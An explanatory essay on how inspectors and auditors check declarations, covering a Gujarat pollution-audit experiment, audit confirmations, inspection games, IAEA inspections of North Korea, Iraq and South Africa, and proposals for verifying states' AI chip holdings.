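Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and that 73 percent had readings in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. The auditors had apparently invented numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

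The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but some continued. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent in that range.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors reported. At plants under the old system, about 44 percent of the colleges' readings were over the limit, and auditors reported only around a third of those violations. Under the reform, they reported about six in seven.

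Better auditors do not explain the difference. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reform. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

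The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of serious violations.

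Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform did little to change that. Under the old system, especially dirty plants appear to have been among those that didn't report, a problem that more honest auditors can't correct.

### Which part of the reform worked

The reform plants got all the first-year changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of assignment, central pay and re-measurement. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

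The bonuses started a year later, which provides some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution under the reform then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomize the timing, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

The researchers estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

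I would be more cautious about applying the results to financial audits. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the pollution directly, and the reform mainly made auditors willing to measure and report it. An accuracy bonus would not have helped an honest auditor who received a convincing forgery from Peregrine's post office box. A second auditor who wrote to the same address would have agreed with the first.

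### How often people confirm a wrong balance

Even an honest auditor who controls the confirmation depends on whoever answers it. Researchers have tested how carefully people answer by deliberately sending them false information. *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (Yeary, 1975) summarizes the early experiments.

They used up to three kinds of request. A *positive* request states a balance and asks for a reply whether or not it is right. A *negative* request asks for a reply only if the balance is wrong, so the auditor treats silence as agreement. A *blank* request leaves the recipient to fill in the balance.

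| Who received the request | What was wrong | Reported the error, positive request | Reported the error, negative request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of a Minnesota bank | A code number | 59% | 44% |
| Borrowers at another bank | Balance about 10% too high | 43% | Not tested |
| Customers of a fuel distributor | Balance a few percent too high or too low | 51% if too high, 46% if too low | 44% if too high, 35% if too low |
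| Members of a credit union | Balance 5% or 10% off | 29% | 17% |

In most of these tests, at least half of the recipients failed to report the error. But many did not reply at all, and an auditor can follow up on a missing reply to a positive request. None of the 30 borrowers at the second bank confirmed the false balance.

False agreement is more dangerous because it looks like evidence. At the Minnesota bank, 91 percent of customers returned the positive form, but only 59 percent reported the wrong number, so roughly a third of all customers sent it back without mentioning the error. The Journal of Accountancy calls signing and returning a request without checking it "say yes" behavior.

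A blank request makes this harder because the recipient has to find the balance, which also takes more effort. At the second bank, 54 percent of borrowers ignored the blank form, while 28 percent ignored the form that stated the correct balance.

In the credit union experiment, members were more likely to report errors that hurt them, such as a loan balance that was too high or a savings balance that was too low. This is somewhat reassuring, because a company that inflates its assets or understates its debts usually makes errors that hurt the people it writes to, which gives them a reason to object.

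These studies are about half a century old and mostly tested ordinary customers. Bank employees whose job is to answer confirmations seem to make far fewer mistakes. *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2020) used data from the largest American confirmation service and found that fewer than 2 percent of electronic requests had errors that required a new confirmation. Auditors were almost five times as likely as bank employees to have made the error, most often by entering an invalid account number.

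That low error rate is weak evidence about fraud, because a successful forgery would not count as an error. It also creates a small risk that an auditor used to mistyped account numbers will assume a rejected number is another typing mistake when the client has invented the account.

### What enforcement cases add

The SEC's enforcement cases, unlike the experiments, involve deliberate deception. Caster and colleagues found a significant number of these cases in which the audited company colluded with its customers, according to a letter from the US Government Accountability Office to the PCAOB (GAO 2009).

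Controlling the confirmation does not protect an auditor against this, because a customer who is part of the fraud will lie even when replying directly to the auditor.

GAO argued that auditors rely too heavily on confirmations and opposed a presumption that they should confirm what customers owe. It feared that a fixed procedure would leave auditors too little time to investigate possible collusion. It also pointed out that many companies now pay other firms to handle their bills and answer confirmation requests, so the person replying may know little about the transaction.

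The PCAOB nevertheless kept the presumption and later added cash. I think it was right about cash, because a bank usually has less reason than a customer to help a company lie about its balance. But GAO's advice that the auditor should also control *which* third parties to ask is useful for both banks and customers, because a company that can steer the auditor to its friends doesn't need to intercept any mail.

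### A simple inspection game

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of an inspector and an inspected party that may want to break the rules. Researchers developed such models for arms control in the 1960s and later applied them to auditing and environmental checks, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). The inspector aims first to deter cheating and, if that fails, to detect it as reliably and quickly as possible, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

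In the simplest model, the inspected party gains *g* if it cheats undetected, loses *L* if the inspector catches it cheating, and earns zero if it is honest. The inspector visits with probability *q*, and a visit detects any cheating with probability *d*.

The chance of getting caught is *qd*, so the expected value of cheating is

(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *L* = *g* − *qd*(*g* + *L*).

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is below zero, which means that the inspection rate must satisfy

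*q* > *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)).

Suppose a cheater gains 10 if undetected and loses 40 if caught, and an inspector who tests real goods detects cheating on 80 percent of visits. Honesty is the better choice if the inspector visits more than 10 / (0.8 × (10 + 40)), or 25 percent, of the time.

Now suppose the inspector relies on bank letters and notices a forgery only 2 percent of the time. The formula gives a required inspection rate of 10 / (0.02 × 50), or 1,000 percent. The rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a cheater can expect to gain however often the inspector visits.

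| Inspection rate | Expected gain from cheating, genuine checks (*d* = 0.8) | Expected gain from cheating, forged evidence (*d* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 25% | 0 | 9.75 |
| 50% | −10 | 9.5 |
| 100% | −30 | 9.0 |

Raising the rate of genuine checks from 10 to 50 percent turns a fraud with a high expected gain into one with a large expected loss. Against the forgery, even a tenfold increase in inspections cuts the expected gain by less than a tenth.

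Heavier penalties do not easily solve this either. At a detection rate of 2 percent, the loss from getting caught would have to exceed 490, more than twelve times the original penalty, even if the inspector came every time. Wasendorf was sentenced to 50 years, but while he controlled the post office box he had little reason to expect punishment.

The more useful step is to raise the detection rate, *d*, for instance by writing to the bank at an independently checked address. In the example, deterrence is impossible if *d* is 20 percent or less. Above that level, the inspector can choose between better checks and more frequent ones.

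### Why the inspector's pay belongs in the formula

The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the inspector finds a violation multiplied by the chance that the inspector reports it once found. An auditor who finds every violation but reports only a quarter of them has a *d* of 0.25.

In Gujarat, auditors reported around 35 percent of violations under the old system and about 86 percent under the reform. If we treat these shares as *d* and keep the same gain and penalty, the required inspection rate falls from 57 percent to 23 percent. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the plants' real gains and losses, but it shows how changing who hires and pays the inspector could cut the inspections a regulator needs by more than half.

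The auditors were themselves in an inspection game, with the colleges as their inspectors. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of being re-measured, so an auditor with ten independently selected readings had an 89 percent chance that the colleges would re-measure at least one. The bonuses meant that false readings could cost the auditor money.

The researchers also fixed the re-measurement rate in advance, which helped. If an inspector decides before each visit whether it is worth the expense, visits look wasteful once cheating has been deterred. The inspector then visits less often, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Committing publicly to a rate while keeping the dates secret avoids this problem.

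Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the inspected party knows the odds and cares only about expected value, but a manager facing bankruptcy may gamble on a fraud with a poor chance of success. It also assumes that the inspector knows *d*. An auditor who believes that forged letters are genuine will think *d* is 80 percent, inspect a quarter of the time and expect no fraud.

### Rotation and joint audits

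Gujarat's reform took the choice of auditor away from the plant. A milder option is *mandatory rotation*, which makes a company change audit firms after a set number of years. The current firm then has less future income to protect and knows that a successor will review its work. After Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies had to change only the lead partner, although three former SEC chairmen had argued for changing the whole firm.

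The main evidence for rotating auditors is that Arthur Andersen's former clients restated their accounts at a high rate once they had to change auditors. But the new auditors were looking unusually hard for old problems just after Enron, so routine rotation would probably uncover less.

Gujarat provides evidence against relying on rotation alone. Plants there already had to change audit firms every three years, and the reports were still false. Each plant also chose its next firm, so an auditor about to lose one client could use a reputation for leniency to find another.

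Parmalat also worked around auditor rotation. Italy required listed companies to change auditors after nine years, and Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton as the group's main auditor in 1999. But Grant Thornton kept auditing some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, where the forged Bank of America letter turned up.

Opponents argue that a new auditor doesn't know the business and is easier to mislead. This is a serious objection for a company with hundreds of subsidiaries. Research by Mara Cameran and colleagues on Italy's rule found lower-quality earnings figures in a new auditor's first three years than in later years, although such measures detect ordinary manipulation better than outright fraud. Duflo and colleagues accept that learning a client's books is costly and suggest that financial auditors may need assignments longer than a year.

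The length of the limit on an auditor's tenure also matters. Germany's reform law after Wirecard ended the option of extending a ten-year limit, but EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for almost ten years. A five-year limit would have brought in another firm much sooner, though other companies would also have had to change auditors more often.

In a *joint audit*, two firms share the work and sign one opinion, so some knowledge of the client remains when one firm leaves. France has long required joint audits for companies that publish group accounts. Denmark dropped a similar requirement in 2005, and Cédric Lesage and colleagues found that joint audits there had cost more without a measurable gain in quality, possibly because each firm relies on the other to do the difficult work.

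Two auditors improve detection only if one can catch what the other misses. If each has an independent 35 percent chance of finding and reporting a fraud, together they have a 58 percent chance. But if they split the accounts and only one examines the bank balances, the chance of catching a false balance is still 35 percent. If both accept the same trustee's letter, the chance may be close to zero.

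## How inspectors tested the weapons-related declarations of North Korea, Iraq and South Africa

In the early 1990s, international weapons inspectors doubted the declarations of North Korea, Iraq and South Africa, and could not settle those doubts from the governments' own paperwork. North Korea and Iraq had submitted incomplete declarations. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart, and inspectors had to work out whether it had declared all its uranium.

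### Correctness and completeness

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most members may use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Each of them must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that no nuclear material goes into weapons. The state first sends the IAEA an initial report with its declared inventory of nuclear material.

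Inspectors then check whether the report is *correct*, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated form and amount, and *complete*, meaning that the state has left out nothing that belongs on it. The check for correctness is like an auditor's test of whether assets exist, except that inspectors also measure the material.

For about two decades, IAEA inspectors mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct, by visiting the facilities it had listed and checking the material there. The agreements also allowed *special inspections* of other places if the agency found the state's information inadequate, but the IAEA did not use this power to look for suspected undeclared material until 1993. Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector, recalled in a discussion published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that after Iraq and North Korea the agency decided "correctness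 is not good enough".

### The material balance

Inspectors check declared material with a *material balance*, which compares the amount that should be in a plant with the amount they measure. The gap is called *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − measured closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships out 790, it should have 110 left. If inspectors then measure 106, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kilograms.

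A gap of 4 kilograms doesn't mean that anybody took material, because every number in the formula is a measurement and has some error. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 percent and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the MUF is about 5.7 kilograms, so errors alone would often produce a gap that large.

If inspectors accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time, they must ignore any gap below 1.65 standard deviations, or about 9.3 kilograms. A theft would have to reach 3.3 standard deviations, or about 19 kilograms, to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and a theft of that size would set off the alarm only about 40 percent of the time. More visits would not help much unless the instruments also improved. Auditors don't have this problem with cash, because banks record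 balances to the cent.

The balance also covers only material that the state records. A state with a secret plant and a secret supply of uranium could have a MUF of zero at every declared site. But nuclear processes leave by-products, and inspectors who measure them can sometimes tell that the state's declaration of the main product is wrong.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The country sent its initial report on 4 May. Its foreign minister told a visiting American delegation that the IAEA would "be able to see anything it likes" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

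North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearly finished plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to an account published by the United Nations. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990 and had never separated any more.

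Inspectors in North Korea sampled plutonium and waste from the same plant. The mix of plutonium isotopes in used fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and separating the plutonium leaves traces with the same mix in the waste. The separated plutonium and the waste did not match each other, and neither fitted the declared history of the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In another statement, the IAEA said the waste showed that there should be some plutonium North Korea had not declared.

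According to the usual technical account, inspectors could also tell when the plutonium had been separated. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples reportedly gave dates in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although North Korea had admitted to only one separation campaign.

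The IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams would mean a laboratory experiment, while several kilograms might be enough for a bomb. The waste from the undeclared campaigns would probably show which it was, and the United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures that seemed to be connected with that waste.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit one suspected waste site, a building under military control, where they saw one storey. The agency later received information that the building had another level below ground, and asked to go back and take samples. It also asked to see a second site, across the road from a waste store that inspectors had already visited.

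North Korea refused access, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program, and that the IAEA should not use information from a third party. The second objection had some merit, since the United States was North Korea's enemy and could have used inspectors to look inside its military bases. But the agency had evidence besides the images. It replied that its own samples and North Korea's statements had already cast doubt on the initial report.

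On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked for access to the sites under its special inspection clause. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which asked it to reconsider leaving. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still did not open the sites.

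Access then got worse, and by December 1993 inspectors had done no work in North Korea since September, according to the IAEA. The following spring North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel. Inspectors could have measured selected rods to work out how long the fuel had been in the reactor and how much plutonium it had produced. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, warned that this chance would "be lost within days", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, but North Korea kept unloading. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor and postponed the question of past production. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the IAEA has never been able to confirm the 1992 report.

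### Iraq's undeclared enrichment program

The IAEA pressed North Korea so hard partly because it had just missed a far bigger program in Iraq. Time's *Bomb Brigades* described the demand for a special inspection as an attempt to avoid a similar embarrassment.

During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. But Iraq was also trying to produce highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent uranium-235 and can be used in bombs at higher concentrations. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings Iraq had not declared.

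After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and let inspectors go wherever they needed to. Iraq's first declaration left out its uranium enrichment program. In June, intelligence reports led inspectors to a military base, where Iraqi guards kept them out and fired into the air while a convoy of trucks drove away. The inspectors photographed the trucks, which were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Within two weeks, Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment.

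Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, counts Iraq among three countries that had built nuclear weapons or come close. Iraq made this progress while it was a treaty member under regular inspection. Even a perfect material balance for the fuel at Tuwaitha would not have revealed the enrichment work, because the calutrons used other uranium.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which handled everything except nuclear weapons, had more trouble with biological weapons. Iraq maintained that its biological program had only ever consisted of ten people doing basic defensive research. A biological weapons program doesn't need a rare metal or a huge factory, and much of its equipment is also used in hospitals or breweries.

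But anyone who grows bacteria by the tonne has to feed them. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said that these were for diagnostic tests in hospitals, and that somebody had ordered too much by mistake. A report from the United Nations (1995) took this explanation apart:

- Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them nearly two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the product for four to five years.
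- The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less, because the contents spoil soon after opening.
- The order left out the types that hospitals use most, but the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. This would mean that Iraq had supplied only hospitals in areas that later had riots. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

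Measurement error could hardly explain the loss of 17 tonnes out of 39. UNSCOM needed a reliable figure for how much Iraq had received, so it sought evidence from the sellers' side. In December 1994 it asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel supplied copies of documents on the sale of 10 tonnes of media by Oxoid, a British company, according to a newspaper report cited by JTA, a Jewish news agency. The rest of the 39 tonnes came from Oxoid and a Swiss company, Fluka, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*. Another potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains, which Iraq flatly denied.

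These sales records served the same purpose as banks' direct replies to auditors, because Iraq had not written them and could not change them. Obtaining them took more diplomacy, because a company that has sold supplies to a germ weapons program may want to keep the sale secret. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, kept the suppliers' names out of public reports so that the companies would keep cooperating.

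On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents, but denied that it had put any into weapons. The evidence about the growth media was probably a major reason for the admission. But Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift its economic sanctions, and had hinted in May that it would discuss the biological program if UNSCOM declared other parts of its work finished.

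Iraq then submitted a written declaration in August. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media use to explain the missing tonnes. An inspected party that knows the inspectors' total can invent a history that matches it.

Three days after Iraq handed over the declaration, Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programs, fled the country. Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding this from the rest of the government. UNSCOM then obtained a large store of documents. They showed that Iraq had produced the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale and had not declared at least $100 million of purchases for its chemical weapons complex. Supplier records had already forced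 Iraq to stop denying that it had a biological program, but it admitted to the weapons only because Kamel defected.

Iraq had also overstated how many missiles it had destroyed. In 1991 it destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, and it told UNSCOM that these included 89 missiles when the true number was 83. It inflated the count to hide that it was making missile engines itself.

In 1999, UNSCOM still could not draw up a material balance for Iraq's biological program because the figures for what Iraq had made and destroyed were unreliable. It told the United Nations (1999) that there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance" and that it was still waiting for several governments to send information about Iraq's purchases.

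After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Anyone who had assumed that the missing material still existed would have been wrong. Few people had believed Iraq when it said that the weapons were gone, because it had lied about its programs for years.

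### South Africa's old plant records

South Africa gave inspectors much more help. It had made highly enriched uranium (HEU) for its bombs at a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. By 6 September 1991 it had dismantled the bombs, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state nuclear company, the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). Ten days later it signed a safeguards agreement. Its initial report therefore listed the uranium from the bombs but did not mention that South Africa had built them.

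The IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the report was complete. The inspectors could weigh and measure the HEU in front of them, but they also had to find out whether the plant had ever produced more, so they reviewed its operating history.

The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the agency's team checked these records against each other. They included logs of uranium entering and leaving the plant, records of which parts of the plant were running, and electricity use since 1980. The team made random checks across the whole period, looked closely at times when production had risen or fallen, and took many samples of the uranium.

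The AEC had written all these records itself, and consistent paperwork had proved nothing at McKesson & Robbins. But the enrichment plant's records also had to fit the inspectors' own measurements. A forger would have had to invent 15 years of plausible logs for a complicated machine, including its breakdowns, which is possible but much harder than inventing Canadian warehouses, as happened at McKesson & Robbins.

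South Africa's figures for uranium-235 did not quite balance, mainly because of uncertainty about the waste. An enrichment plant turns natural uranium into a little enriched uranium and a great deal of depleted uranium, known as tails. Apart from losses, all the uranium-235 that goes in ends up in one or the other. South Africa had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but it thought the tails were almost worthless and had never analyzed them properly.

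Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the numbers. The plant left about 370,600 kilograms of tails, of which 0.456 percent was uranium-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. That tiny percentage of a huge amount comes to 263 kilograms:

370,600 × 0.00071 ≈ 263.

Two standard deviations are therefore about 526 kilograms, which is the uncertainty South Africa published. Cochran estimated that the plant had made enough HEU for 12 bombs, with about 55 kilograms of uranium-235 in each. The uncertainty was therefore equal to the uranium-235 in nine or ten bombs. South Africa said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of the uncertainty, but a fifth would still be enough for nearly two bombs.

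Arithmetic could not close that gap, so the team also asked how much HEU the plant *could* have made, given when and how well it had run. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the inspectors examined many thousands of records and got explanations that greatly reduced the discrepancy. They found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of HEU matched what the plant could have produced. Like auditors giving reasonable assurance, the IAEA attached no percentage to this conclusion. It had not yet resolved a separate discrepancy at a second, larger plant that made reactor fuel.

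The inspectors had missed the bombs in 1992, even though they had gone to the right places. They visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp inside. South African officials said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported "no evidence" that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at the site. This was true, but South Africa had drilled two deep shafts there for tests that it never carried out.

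President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its secret documents. Waldo Stumpf, who had led the dismantling and later ran the AEC, argued that the treaty did not require South Africa to declare a program it had already ended. He may be right about the law, but inspectors had spent more than a year checking uranium without knowing what it had been for.

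The announcement gave inspectors new records to compare. The AEC's accounts of HEU sent to and returned by the weapons makers matched, as did the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts and in the logbooks. Nobody had kept records of natural and depleted uranium.

South Africa had invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason", but to protect its foreign suppliers, it would not show them the shipping documents for some of the uranium it had imported. The IAEA therefore had to accept South Africa's word on some of its receipts, the kind of record UNSCOM had used to catch Iraq.

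### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded to these cases with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997 and that states can sign on top of their safeguards agreements. It does little to improve the measurement of declared material. Most of it is about finding material and activities that a state has not declared:

- **A longer declaration.** The state must also report its uranium mines, its enrichment research, its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site.
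- **Trade records.** The state reports its exports of specialized nuclear equipment and must confirm its imports if the agency asks. Inspectors can then compare the seller's declaration with the buyer's.
- **Access at short notice.** Inspectors can usually visit a declared nuclear site or certain other places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site for an inspection.
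- **Environmental samples.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium at many more locations.

At Tuwaitha these rules would have given inspectors the right to enter the buildings next door. They would have helped less in finding secret sites elsewhere in Iraq, because inspectors still need a reason to ask about a particular place. The state can also restrict what inspectors see there, for example to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build nuclear weapons.

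If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities under the protocol, it can conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Reaching that conclusion can take a long time even for a cooperative state. South Africa adopted the protocol in 2002, and the agency first drew this conclusion about it in its statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. That was 19 years after South Africa's initial report.

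Around 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but signing is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline. North Korea never signed. Iran applied the protocol for a few years but stopped in 2021.

### Outside evidence and refused access

Company auditors mostly ask for documents, and the inspectors had other kinds of evidence as well.

| Case | Evidence the state did not supply | What happened over access |
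|---|---|---|
| North Korea, plutonium | Results from the inspectors' samples, American satellite images | North Korea refused two sites, and the amount of plutonium stayed unknown |
| Iraq, enrichment | Intelligence, photographs of the trucks | Guards blocked the inspectors, and Iraq confessed within two weeks |
| Iraq, biological weapons | Sales records, a defector | Sanctions continued, and Iraq confessed in stages |
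| South Africa, uranium | The inspectors' own measurements | South Africa opened every site they asked to see but withheld some shipping papers |

The physical samples were the hardest evidence to fake. North Korea handed over both the plutonium and the waste, and evidently did not expect inspectors to learn so much by comparing them. Auditors have no comparable chemical test for a forged bank letter. Sales records are closer to what auditors already use, and they suit anything that a state has to buy from abroad. For most states that includes AI chips, which come from a few manufacturers that keep production records. But sales records only show what arrived. UNSCOM knew how much growth media Iraq had bought and still could not account for 17 tonnes of it.

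Inspectors and auditors also differ in what they can do after a refusal. An auditor can withhold an opinion, and lenders may then demand their money back. Wirecard was insolvent a week after EY's doubts became public. The IAEA can only report a breach to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Iraq gave way because it had lost a war and could not freely sell its oil. North Korea faced much less pressure, and it kept the size of its plutonium stock secret by refusing inspectors the access they wanted at two sites.

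## Checking a state's declared AI chips and data centers

No treaty limits how many AI chips a state may own, so no international inspectorate counts them. But researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could do it. Most of their proposals start with the state's own declaration, as nuclear inspections do.

### Registers, counts and cameras

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a plan that needs no new technology. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, and they assume that governments are worried enough to let each other's inspectors in. The plan works like this:

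1. Each state lists the data centers that hold its AI chips and counts the chips in each one.
2. Data center operators enter every chip in a register with its owner and location, and update the entry when the chip changes hands.
3. Inspectors visit the listed sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips.
4. If the state could move chips and use them between visits, cameras watch the chips continuously and guards control who enters and leaves.
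5. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

The weakest step is compiling the initial list of chips. Millions of AI chips already existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. A new register would omit any chips already hidden.

Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They think a search might find an undeclared site with more than about 50,000 chips. But the world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several small sites.

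### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further and wrote the full text of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia data center GPU, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

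These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much training compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply chain records, compulsory reports, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then check how the chips were being used, because genuine chips in the declared building can still be used for forbidden work.

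That second check resembles a material balance for computing time. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 1.08 million chip-hours could still deliver about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the treaty's limit. Inspectors at a site this large would therefore need to account for more than 95 percent of its chip-hours.

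### Six kinds of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors must verify that a state has described its declared computing correctly, that its known data centers have no spare time for undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centers. The paper proposes six layers of evidence for this:

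- security features inside the chips, which could log what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies.

Each complete layer is supposed to be able to verify compliance alone, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest. This would avoid Wirecard's problem, where several documents depended on the same trustee. But the layers are independent only if the state can't control several at once, and a government that can tamper with sensors can probably also coach employees before their interviews.

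Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal accomplices. The scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement because they are less robust than the six layers.

### What a location check can show

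Some of the technology is already in use, mostly to enforce export controls. A server asks a chip to sign a random number and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers, so it is not in China. Delays only make a chip look farther away, so its owner cannot easily make a distant chip seem close.

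The owner could cheat by extracting the chip's key and giving it to another machine in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable government, and estimated that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop.

The method is also imprecise. Tim Fist, a former engineer, said it would locate a chip only at the country level, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That is often enough to catch smuggling. It would be much less useful under a treaty, because China could move chips from a declared building to a secret one in the same province and they would still appear to be in China.

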